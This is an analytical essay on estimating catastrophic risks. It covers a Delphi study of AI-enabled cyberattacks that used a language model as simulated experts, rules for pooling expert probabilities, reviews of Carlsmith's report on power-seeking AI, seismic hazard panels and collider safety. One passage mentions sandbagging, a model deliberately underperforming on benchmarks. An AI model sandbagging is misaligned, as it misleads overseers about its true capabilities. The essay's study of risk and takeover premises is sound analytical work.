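Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a two-round Delphi study of one scenario, and nine agreed. Superforecasters ran a workshop between the rounds. The scenario had ten factors and each benchmark had five tasks, so a full set would have been 50 estimates per expert in each round. To save time, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

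The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Quantities have no upper limit, and the disagreement about them grew as the tasks became harder. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, depending on the expert. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

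Nine scenarios with several benchmark levels require thousands of estimates, too many for a panel, so the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented security specialists with different backgrounds. They averaged the five answers, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the scenario that the panel had also estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower, so the results can differ greatly even when the probabilities agree closely. The experts' estimates of how much AI increases total damage were in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The language model's five answers also varied less than the experts' did, probably in part because five prompts to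 one model are less diverse than nine people. It sometimes gave a lower figure for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though, according to the prompt, this AI could also solve all the easier ones.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. In the other two, the best AI appeared to reduce the damage. The explanation in the language model's output was that unreliable tools would get in skilled attackers' way, but Murray and colleagues found that the shape of the model's distributions also contributed. In the example above, a most likely value of 10 with limits of 5 and 45 gives an average of 15. If the estimate with AI has a most likely value of 11 and limits of 8 and 14, the average is 11. The most likely value rises by 10% but the average falls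 by 27%, only because the second range is narrower and more symmetrical.

Human experts examined the effect of AI in depth in only one scenario, so the count of seven out of nine mostly reflects the language model's judgement. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Even in the human experts' results, a few simulations with very high damage pulled the average above three-quarters of the simulated values.

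### What the distributions leave out

These distributions describe uncertainty about average values, and Murray and colleagues warn that they probably understate the risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm. The models also leave out attack paths that nobody listed, and adding up the nine scenarios doesn't give the total risk from AI misuse.

If benchmark scores understate a model's ability, the damage estimates in every scenario will be too low. This may happen because testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the scores are too low, and that the true damage would in that case be ten times the estimate. The expected damage is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times the original estimate. Running a simulation more times won't reveal this error if the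 scores are treated as correct.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Murray co-authored, reports on a 2026 workshop where 22 experts discussed such problems. According to the paper, most current models assume independent parameters, and this assumption is rarely justified. Dropping it is difficult partly because of the work involved. The ten factors in the Delphi study form 45 pairs that might be correlated, so asking about every pair would nearly double the number of questions for each expert.

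Researchers also have not agreed on whether to use event trees, Bayesian networks or something else for a given AI risk. If two groups model the same scenario differently, their results are hard to compare.

Each source of data has its own weakness. A benchmark shows whether an AI has a capability, but provides little evidence of how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident reports often don't record whether attackers used AI. Experts are expensive to consult, and they struggle to give informed judgements without benchmark and incident data. The baseline of attacks made without AI will also become harder to estimate, because as more attackers use AI undetected, researchers will be able to confidently describe fewer attacks as unaided. Jackson and colleagues expect that the only way to measure AI's contribution may then be controlled trials, in which recruited participants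 attempt the same tasks with and without it.

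## Combining several experts, link by link or on the conclusion

When several experts each estimate every link of a chain, an analyst can combine their estimates link by link or combine only their conclusions, and the choice can change the result. Suppose expert A gives two links probabilities of 90% and 10%, and expert B gives them 10% and 90%. Both experts put the conclusion at 9%, so averaging their conclusions gives 9%. Averaging the links first gives 50% for each link and 25% for the conclusion, almost three times what either expert believes.

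### A majority for every premise

The same thing happens when groups vote. Suppose three engineers vote on whether the dam's gates will jam and whether the flood warning will fail. The first expects both, the second expects only the gates to jam, and the third expects only the warning to fail. Two of the three expect the gates to jam and two expect the warning to fail, but only one expects both. A majority vote would therefore accept each claim but reject their combination.

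This is known as the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) explain that it illustrates a general theorem they had proved earlier. Under that theorem, no voting rule can guarantee consistent group judgements if it allows members to hold any consistent views, counts all members equally, and decides every claim in the same way from the votes on that claim alone.

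Averaging probabilities can avoid the inconsistency, as long as the analyst averages the probabilities of whole outcomes and works out the links afterwards. In the two-expert example, the average probability of the first link is 50%, and the average probability that both links hold is 9%. The second link, given the first, is therefore 9/50, or 18%. This is much lower than the simple average of 50% because the second link supposes that the first is true. A gave the first link 90% and B gave it only 10%, so if it turns out to be true, A's opinion should count nine times as much as B's:

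0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

For a chain of any length, an analyst can average the experts' answers at each link, weighting each answer by the probability that expert gave to all the earlier links holding. The product of these weighted averages equals the average of the experts' conclusions.

In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (2017), Dietrich and List examine the opposite order, which they call the premise-based approach. The group first combines its probabilities for certain basic events, then uses these to constrain the probabilities of everything else. This makes sense when the experts know about different things. If A is a hydrologist who has studied storms and B is an engineer who has studied gates, the analyst might use A's 0.9 for the storm and B's 0.9 for the gates. Neither expert believes the product, 81%, but it could still be the best estimate available.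 The 25% is harder to defend, because it gives both experts equal weight on both links and ignores how their answers fit together.

### Mean, median or odds

In that example, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of the odds all give 25% in one order and 9% in the other. Usually the choice of rule matters too. (With only two estimates, the median is the same as the mean.)

| Two estimates | Mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
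|---|---|---|
| 80% and 99% | 89.5% | 95.2% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 50% and 1 in 10 trillion | 25% | about 1 in 3 million |

The first row comes from a forum comment, *aggregating forecasts*, in favour of pooling odds. The two estimates are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, and their geometric mean is about 20 to 1. Pooling odds also has a theoretical advantage over averaging probabilities. If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, it multiplies the pooled odds by that factor too, so people get the same result whether they pool before or after hearing the evidence.

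Supporters also cite two large comparisons on forecasting questions, in which the geometric mean of the odds did better than the mean and the median. In one of them, the geometric mean of the probabilities did better still. These comparisons need questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence on how to combine estimates of one in a million.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* takes the other side and uses the second row as an example. The third row is a stronger case from a forum discussion. Two surveyors estimate the chance that a holiday flat will collapse on any given night. One says 50% and the other says practically zero, so one of them must have made a terrible mistake. If the guest has no idea which one, the chance of a collapse is 25%. Pooling the odds gives a much lower figure, and a guest who relied on it would stay in the flat.

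The right rule therefore depends on why the experts disagree. If each has a different piece of the evidence, pooling the odds is reasonable. If they believe in rival models and only one can be right, the mean is correct. The median protects against a careless answer or a typo, but it would also ignore two surveyors out of five who had noticed a crack.

### Twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy asked people including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and published twelve of the reviews. Most of the reviewers gave their own probabilities for his six premises. The product column shows each reviewer's probabilities multiplied together.

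| Reviewer | 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Large failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
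| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% (five links) | 2% |
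| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |

The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Most of the overall figures are simply the product of the reviewer's links, but Kokotajlo put the risk at 65% even though his links multiply to about 44%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and the 21-point gap shows how much that worry affected his estimate. By his figures, there is a 33% chance that APS systems are feasible by 2070 but a later premise fails. If the extra 21 points come from those cases, nearly two-thirds of them end in catastrophe anyway. If catastrophe can happen only when every premise holds, his last five links would have to average about 97% to produce his overall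 estimate, but he gave the alignment premise 75%. Pooling only his links would leave out the additional risk included in his 65% estimate.

The sceptics also doubt different premises. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely to be feasible by 2070, the first anonymous reviewer expects warnings and feedback to prevent large failures, and Thorstad finds both the alignment premise and permanent disempowerment extremely improbable. This makes the order of combination important. For the nine reviewers who answered all six questions, the three rules give six different results:

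| Rule | Combine each link, then multiply | Multiply each person's links, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.6% | 1.3% |

Taking the median for each link and then combining the links gives a higher result than taking the median of the experts' conclusions, because one sceptic has little effect on a link's median. The anonymous reviewer gave the premise about large failures only 10%, which limits that reviewer's own conclusion to at most 10%, but the median for that premise is still 63%. Every premise has a median of at least 50%, yet the median conclusion is 3.5%. The committee of engineers similarly accepted each claim but rejected the combination.

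With the mean, combining each link first gives the lower result because the reviewers who give high answers to one premise tend to give high answers to others. Weighting each answer by what the reviewer gave to the earlier premises removes the discrepancy:

| Premise | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 3 | 52% | 62% |
| 4 | 58% | 66% |
| 5 | 53% | 74% |
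| 6 | 84% | 94% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

At premise 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland together have 59% of the weight and Thorstad has almost none. This is appropriate because the question assumes that four things have happened that Kokotajlo and Lifland largely expected and Thorstad thought almost impossible.

A single extreme answer can also dominate the result. Leaving out Thorstad raises the bottom right-hand figure in the table of rules from 1.3% to 5.2%, but raises the mean above it only from 11.2% to 12.6%. The mean is more sensitive to pessimists. The mean of all twelve reviewers' overall figures, treating the two limits as exact, is about 17%, and Soares and Kokotajlo account for 70% of that. These figures don't measure expert opinion in general, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers rather than sampling them at random.

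### The superforecasters' answers

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund started a second review of the report by superforecasters. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract. Carlsmith describes the outcome in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

The superforecasters first wrote reviews and gave probabilities in isolation. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where these reviewers could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add their own forecasts. In May 2023, everyone could update their forecasts one last time, and Good Judgment took the median of the final forecasts.

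| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Large failures | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 1% | |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises, taken together, twice the probability that Carlsmith did, and gave the last three about a fiftieth of his. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after people build AI systems that are hard to align. The superforecasters think we will probably avoid a trillion dollars of damage, and that even if we don't, we will almost certainly keep control.

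The forecasters' median estimates for the links multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate of the overall risk was 1%. The product of the medians can differ from the median product even if every forecaster multiplied correctly, so this gap doesn't prove that multiplying gives too low an answer. For the nine earlier reviewers, the product of the medians was almost three times the median product. Each forecaster was also asked whether their own product differed much from their direct estimate, and in which direction. Those answers are better evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy than the gap between 0.2% and 1%.

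The spreadsheet of individual forecasts also needed some adjustments. One forecaster had answered twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the two answers. The spreadsheet listed another forecaster as giving 0.01% to several questions, but the written review gave no answer to one of them and "<.5% or 5%" to another. Using 5% instead of 0.01% would greatly change the result of a rule that pools odds.

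### Different definitions and dates

Good Judgment's forecasters also gave a median 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if AGI arrives by then, a median 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. The same group gave an 80% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. If every AGI would count as an APS system, these forecasts imply a 40% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but AGI will not have arrived. Carlsmith accepts that the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but leaves open whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

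The 6% and the 1% are hard to compare. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, but that figure covers an extra 130 years, includes catastrophes that don't follow Carlsmith's six premises, and leaves out worlds where AGI arrives after 2070. Both answers can be right if a good part of the danger comes after 2070. Quoting the 1% as the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI leaves out that later danger.

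Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly in response. The arguments in the reviews he had read hadn't changed his mind, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters' numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. He was especially unwilling to defer on the last premise, which is largely an ethical judgement. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only to 0.5%, so this ethical disagreement explains little of the overall gap.

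He concedes that he can't ignore the result entirely. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones have to make him less worried. Suppose he started at 10%, thought there was a 70% chance that their numbers would be lower than his, and would have moved to 17% if they weren't. His new estimate x has to satisfy

0.7 × x + 0.3 × 17% = 10%

which gives 7%. The more surprising their low numbers were, the further he would have to move. Carlsmith thinks he would have expected them, which is a fair reason for a small change. He also admits that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they weigh them. If so, finding their written arguments unconvincing is a weaker reason to disregard their numbers.

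### What correlated answers prove

A 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong used the first group's answers to argue that staged estimates come out too low. It converted the reviewers' probabilities to log odds and calculated the correlation between every pair of premises. Thirteen of the fifteen correlations were positive, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time if the correlations were independent of one another. They aren't, and the essay says readers should put almost no trust in this test. But the pattern is real. In the nine complete reviews, the correlation between the alignment and disempowerment premises is 0.93, or 0.79 without Thorstad's review.

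But disagreement between people is different from dependence within one person's view. Suppose two reviewers both think two links are independent. One gives each link 0.9 and gets 81%, and the other gives each link 0.1 and gets 1%. Across the two reviewers, the answers for the two links are perfectly correlated, yet neither reviewer was wrong to multiply. Conversely, if every engineer gave the same figures for the dam, their answers would show no correlation, even though the gates are much more likely to jam in a record storm.

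The correlation does matter to a reader who can't decide between the two reviewers. As with any doubt that two links share, she should average the reviewers' conclusions, which gives 41%, instead of averaging each link before multiplying, which gives 25%. The reviewers' correlations therefore show how large an error averaging link by link can cause, but not that any reviewer was wrong.

The essay also makes an argument about individuals, which is better than its statistical one. People usually estimate such risks because others disagree with them. Each time a premise they doubted comes true, they should put more trust in the people who expected it, even if they don't understand why those people were right.

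Thorstad's figures provide a test. Suppose that, once the first two premises hold, he gives some small probability c to Kokotajlo's outlook being right about everything that follows. If premises 3 and 4 then come true, that probability rises to

c × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.3) = 2,250 × c

Kokotajlo puts the probability of disempowerment at 95%. For Thorstad to keep his own estimate at 0.5%, c has to be below about 1 in 430,000, which requires remarkable confidence that another reviewer is mistaken. Thorstad could reply that his doubts about permanent disempowerment are separate from his doubts about alignment, so Kokotajlo might be right about one and wrong about the other. Even then, Thorstad needs to be 99.5% sure of those separate doubts after events have already gone very differently from what he expected.

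### One expert and the risk of earthquakes

Engineers encountered the problem of extreme answers in the 1980s, when two studies estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covering 69 sites, and EPRI, the industry's research institute, sponsored the other. The hazard depends mainly on how often earthquakes of each size happen near a plant and how strongly they would shake the ground there. Livermore asked separate groups of experts about frequency and shaking. EPRI used teams of geoscientists to estimate frequency, but for shaking its analysts weighted several existing models themselves.

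The studies' medians were fairly close, but their means differed so much that the gap dismayed regulators and engineers for years. According to a National Research Council panel, both studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but Livermore's means were consistently higher.

One of Livermore's ground-motion experts, known as expert 5, had a large influence on its results. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, part of a US Department of Energy standard, reports that Livermore recognised his answers could dominate the upper end, particularly at sites on rock. Two specialists, McCann and McGuire, questioned how he had used data from the western United States to build a model for the east. The document also raises the suspicion that EPRI understated the uncertainty about ground motion, so Livermore's error may not explain the whole gap between the studies.

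An invented panel shows why a single expert matters so much to the mean. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000, and the fifth gives a different answer:

| Fifth expert's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

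In the first row, 96% of the mean comes from one person's answer. In the second, an equally extreme answer in the other direction hardly changes the mean.

The Department of Energy's working group decided not to use the mean from either study and adopted an interim correction factor instead. DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) compares the mean hazard at its Savannah River Site with and without expert 5. By then, Livermore had gone back to its experts and reduced the range of uncertainty about ground motion, and its new draft means were significantly lower than the old ones.

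### The procedure that followed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out a better method. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concludes that differences between such studies come mostly from procedure, not geology. Budnitz and colleagues warn that one indefensibly high answer can "swamp out" all the others and produce a result that even the outlying expert doesn't consider representative of the field.

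Their remedy rests on the argument that policy makers need to know what the whole community of informed scientists thinks, and a panel is only a sample of it. They describe an expert in a past study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale could occur throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this view a weight of 1/5. If the expert agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would share it, a weight of 1/100 represents the community better. In the first row of the invented panel, that change would lower the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

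For the most complex and contested questions, SSHAC recommends a procedure led by one person or a small team, called the technical facilitator and integrator. It works roughly as follows:

1. The facilitator chooses a panel with a wide range of views and agrees on rules for removing anyone who is unprepared or who insists on a single theory.
2. The panellists study the same data and argue about the reasons for their models before they argue about numbers.
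3. Each panellist evaluates all the models, including those of rivals, and gives a best estimate with its uncertainty.
4. Each panellist then estimates what the whole community would say if everyone in it had the same information.
5. The facilitator combines the answers, with equal weights if possible, shows the panel what they imply, and takes responsibility for the result.

Experts agree more easily on the fourth step than on the science. At SSHAC's workshops, experts who disagreed about which ground-motion model was best still gave very similar weights to the full set of models. Intensive discussion also exposes disagreements that come only from confusion about terms. But a forceful panellist may talk the others into a false consensus, so the facilitator is supposed to treat agreement as a convenient result and never as the goal.

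Budnitz and colleagues don't ask whether the outlying expert is right. A method that represents the expert community will repeat the community's mistakes, which a lone dissenter is sometimes the first to notice. Budnitz and colleagues also did not search the two earlier studies for specific errors. The National Research Council's panel had asked them to document how they drew their lessons from past studies, and complained that the published report lacked those details. The claim that procedure caused the differences is therefore plausible but not well documented.

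Even so, the method stayed in use, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since issued updated guidance on it, with four levels of study that increase in cost and complexity. The three sponsors later spent four years on a joint model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, which PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* describes as replacing the models in use since the late 1980s.

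An analyst could apply the fourth step to a chain estimate about AI by also asking each reviewer to estimate the average answers of a hundred equally informed people. If Thorstad and Soares gave similar estimates, the analyst could report a community estimate without deciding which of them is right. Seismologists can say roughly who belongs to their field, but the community for Carlsmith's premises might consist of machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers, economists or forecasters. The choice between them could change the estimate as much as any choice of pooling rule.

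## Allowing for unreliable sources and a flawed argument

Pooling assumes that every expert's answer deserves some weight. An analyst can use the same formula to correct for doubt about whether a source can be trusted at all, and for a suspected mistake in an argument whose sources are all good.

### Discounting a single source

Suppose a source gives a link the probability p. If the source is reliable with probability r, and q is what you would believe without it, the link should get

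r × p + (1 − r) × q

Suppose an engineer puts the chance of jammed gates in a record storm at 25%. You think there is an 80% chance that she inspected the right gates, and you would have said 40% without her estimate. The probability for this link in the chain is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 28%.

Sometimes r is close to zero. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes a figure from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had examined whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. But the physicists' analysis contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that Compton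 made the number up and that it was far too large. An analyst should ignore such a figure and go back to q, which here depends on how convincing the physics is.

### Why discounting every link goes wrong

For example, a chain might have six links, each given a probability of 0.9 by a source that is 80% reliable. If q is 0.5, the probability of each link falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the product falls from 53% to 30%. Much of that drop comes from how the analyst applied the formula, though it looks like ordinary caution.

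One cause is the value of q. Using 0.5 for every link pulls the product towards 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6%, and with ten links towards 0.1%. Few people without any sources would give the conclusion exactly those probabilities. The answer depends on how many parts the analyst divides the question into, as in Grossi's example of the unlisted survival stories. The value of q also has to be conditional on the earlier links being true, which may make it much higher than 0.5.

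The sources may also be reliable or unreliable together. If all six figures come from one report, the analyst should discount for the report's possible unreliability once, rather than once for each figure.

| How the analyst discounts | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 53% |
| Each link separately, with q = 0.5 | 30% |
| Each link separately, with q = 0.8 | 46% |
| The whole report once, with 0.5 for every link if it is unreliable | 43% |
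| The whole report once, with 30% for the conclusion if it is unreliable | 49% |

An expert may have already allowed for her own doubts. Suppose she would have said 97% if she fully trusted her data, but said 90% because she didn't. Discounting the 90% for bad data would then count the same doubt twice. Mechanical discounting also pushes every link's probability towards the middle, a habit Yudkowsky blames for making staged estimates too low.

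When the links are failures of safeguards, the same procedure makes the risk look too high. If three independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million. Discounting each figure with r = 0.8 and q = 0.5 raises the individual failure rates to 10.8% and the joint rate to about 1 in 800.

### When the whole argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to a complete risk assessment. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X given A), because it can't fully allow for its own mistakes. The probability we want is

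P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the report looks very solid, so they put the chance that it is flawed at 1 in 1,000. They think a catastrophe is unlikely even if the report is flawed, and give that 1 in 1,000 too. Then

0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = just over 1 in a million

Allowing for unreliable sources and a flawed argument makes the risk a thousand times the one in a billion that the report concluded, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the catastrophe happened, we should suspect an error in the report before believing that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred. The same two corrections would hardly change a reported risk of 10%.

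Simulations like those for the Drake equation don't allow for the possibility that the argument itself is flawed. They vary the inputs but use the same calculation in every run.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for evidence on how often theories, models and calculations fail. Most of their figures concern calculations and published papers:

| Kind of work | How often it goes wrong |
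|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| Papers that journals would retract if all of them received the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1% to 1% (a statistical estimate) |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in use | about 88% contain an error |

One guess, based on the hospital figures, is that a simple calculation in a risk assessment has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake. Errors can also survive for years in widely used work. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it showed up only on very large lists.

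Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, is an example of a flawed model. The designers understood the theory and knew the stakes, but they left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old is an example of a failed theory. He calculated it from the rate at which the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces more heat.

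These figures show that mistakes are common, but they don't measure how often a mistake changes the conclusion. Most spreadsheet errors presumably don't. If an analyst counts every error as a flaw, P(not A) is large and P(X given not A) is small. If the analyst counts only errors that would overturn the conclusion, P(not A) is small and P(X given not A) is larger. Either definition works if used for both probabilities, but combining an 88% error rate with the risk that follows from a disastrous error would greatly overstate the total risk. The retraction estimate comes closer to measuring serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because serious flaws can go unnoticed, though they add that physics may be less prone to error than biomedicine.

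### Thirty steps to a safe collider

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether it might create a black hole, along with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that he was trying to calm that fear but started a new one about strangelets, which he mentioned as another possibility.

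A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If it were positively charged, it would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in, but a negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, and might keep growing until it had consumed the earth.

Physicists usually answer such worries by pointing to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it makes flies on at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up in the next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly enough to survive.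 They therefore looked for head-on collisions in nature, between two cosmic rays, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how often two lead nuclei in cosmic rays collide almost head-on with at least RHIC's energy.
2. Multiply by p, the unknown chance that such a collision makes a slow strangelet, and add up ten billion years of collisions.
3. The gas that forms a star like the Sun would sweep up about 10^16 × p of these strangelets.
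4. A strangelet would eventually consume its star, releasing even more energy than a supernova.
5. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again. So p is below 10^−19.
6. RHIC makes about 20 billion collisions a year, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is below 2 in a billion a year.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the full argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that at least one does is 0.3%, more than a million times the argument's upper limit on the yearly risk. But this compares the chance of a mistake with the chance of a disaster. Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values at many of the steps, and if a mistake made their limit ten times too low, the corrected limit would still be 2 in 100 million. Most serious mistakes would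 mean that we have no limit on the risk, but they wouldn't make the collider dangerous.

According to Kent, a disaster would still require that strange matter be stable, that negatively charged strangelets exist, and that RHIC be able to make them. He says that physicists generally find the arguments against all three convincing, though a strangelet that met these conditions could plausibly survive and grow. If we assume a 1 in 1,000 probability that all three are true and a 0.3% chance of a flaw, the risk is 3 in a million, about 150 times the limit that Dar and colleagues derived for ten years of operation.

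### Mistakes the experts found

The collider arguments also give some direct evidence about error rates, because several people checked them closely. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow, because if the risk were as high as their upper limit, 500 million years of running would produce one disaster on average, with a 63% chance of at least one.

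Brookhaven had also commissioned its own study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Wilczek and three other physicists. The four physicists thought that theory alone was enough to rule out the danger, and they added limits based on the survival of the Moon. According to Kent, in the first version they described one of these limits, about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the earth over ten years, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after he objected. By then, as he understands it, the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version. In both cases, the public explanation of the result would have been wrong even if the theory, model and calculation were all right.

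However, Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits. A limit of 1 in 10,000 means only that the Moon's survival can't rule out a risk that high, and the real risk may be zero.

Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in arguments from survival (*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, 2005). However often catastrophes destroy planets, observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived so far. Four billion years of life on Earth are therefore no evidence that such catastrophes are rare.

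Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw in the safety case for RHIC, but it matters far more for some dangers than for others. If strangelets were destroying distant stars, we would still be here to see it, so the argument from supernovae mostly holds. Tegmark and Bostrom use the other planets and old stars as evidence that is largely free of the problem. The flaw matters far more for vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see that happen elsewhere, because the bubble would arrive at the same time as the light.

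To cover this case, they used the date of the earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier, before their region was destroyed. From the earth's late formation, they derived an upper limit of one catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven review had suggested that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as a collider would, so they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

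Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction itself contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate once the planets have formed, a planet's chance of surviving any given period doesn't depend on when it formed, so the earth's late formation is no evidence about that rate. The argument works only for catastrophes that also prevent later planets from forming, which asteroids and strangelets don't do. Vacuum decay arguably does, and it is the only danger for which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument, so Kent's objection seems to damage their general claim more than their main result.

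His second objection concerns the factor of a thousand. On the review's most cautious assumptions, it is only ten, which would raise the limit from one in a trillion to one in 10 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom gave no reason to think those assumptions extremely unlikely. Even a 1% chance that they are right doubles the limit:

0.99 × 10^−12 + 0.01 × 10^−10 = 2 × 10^−12

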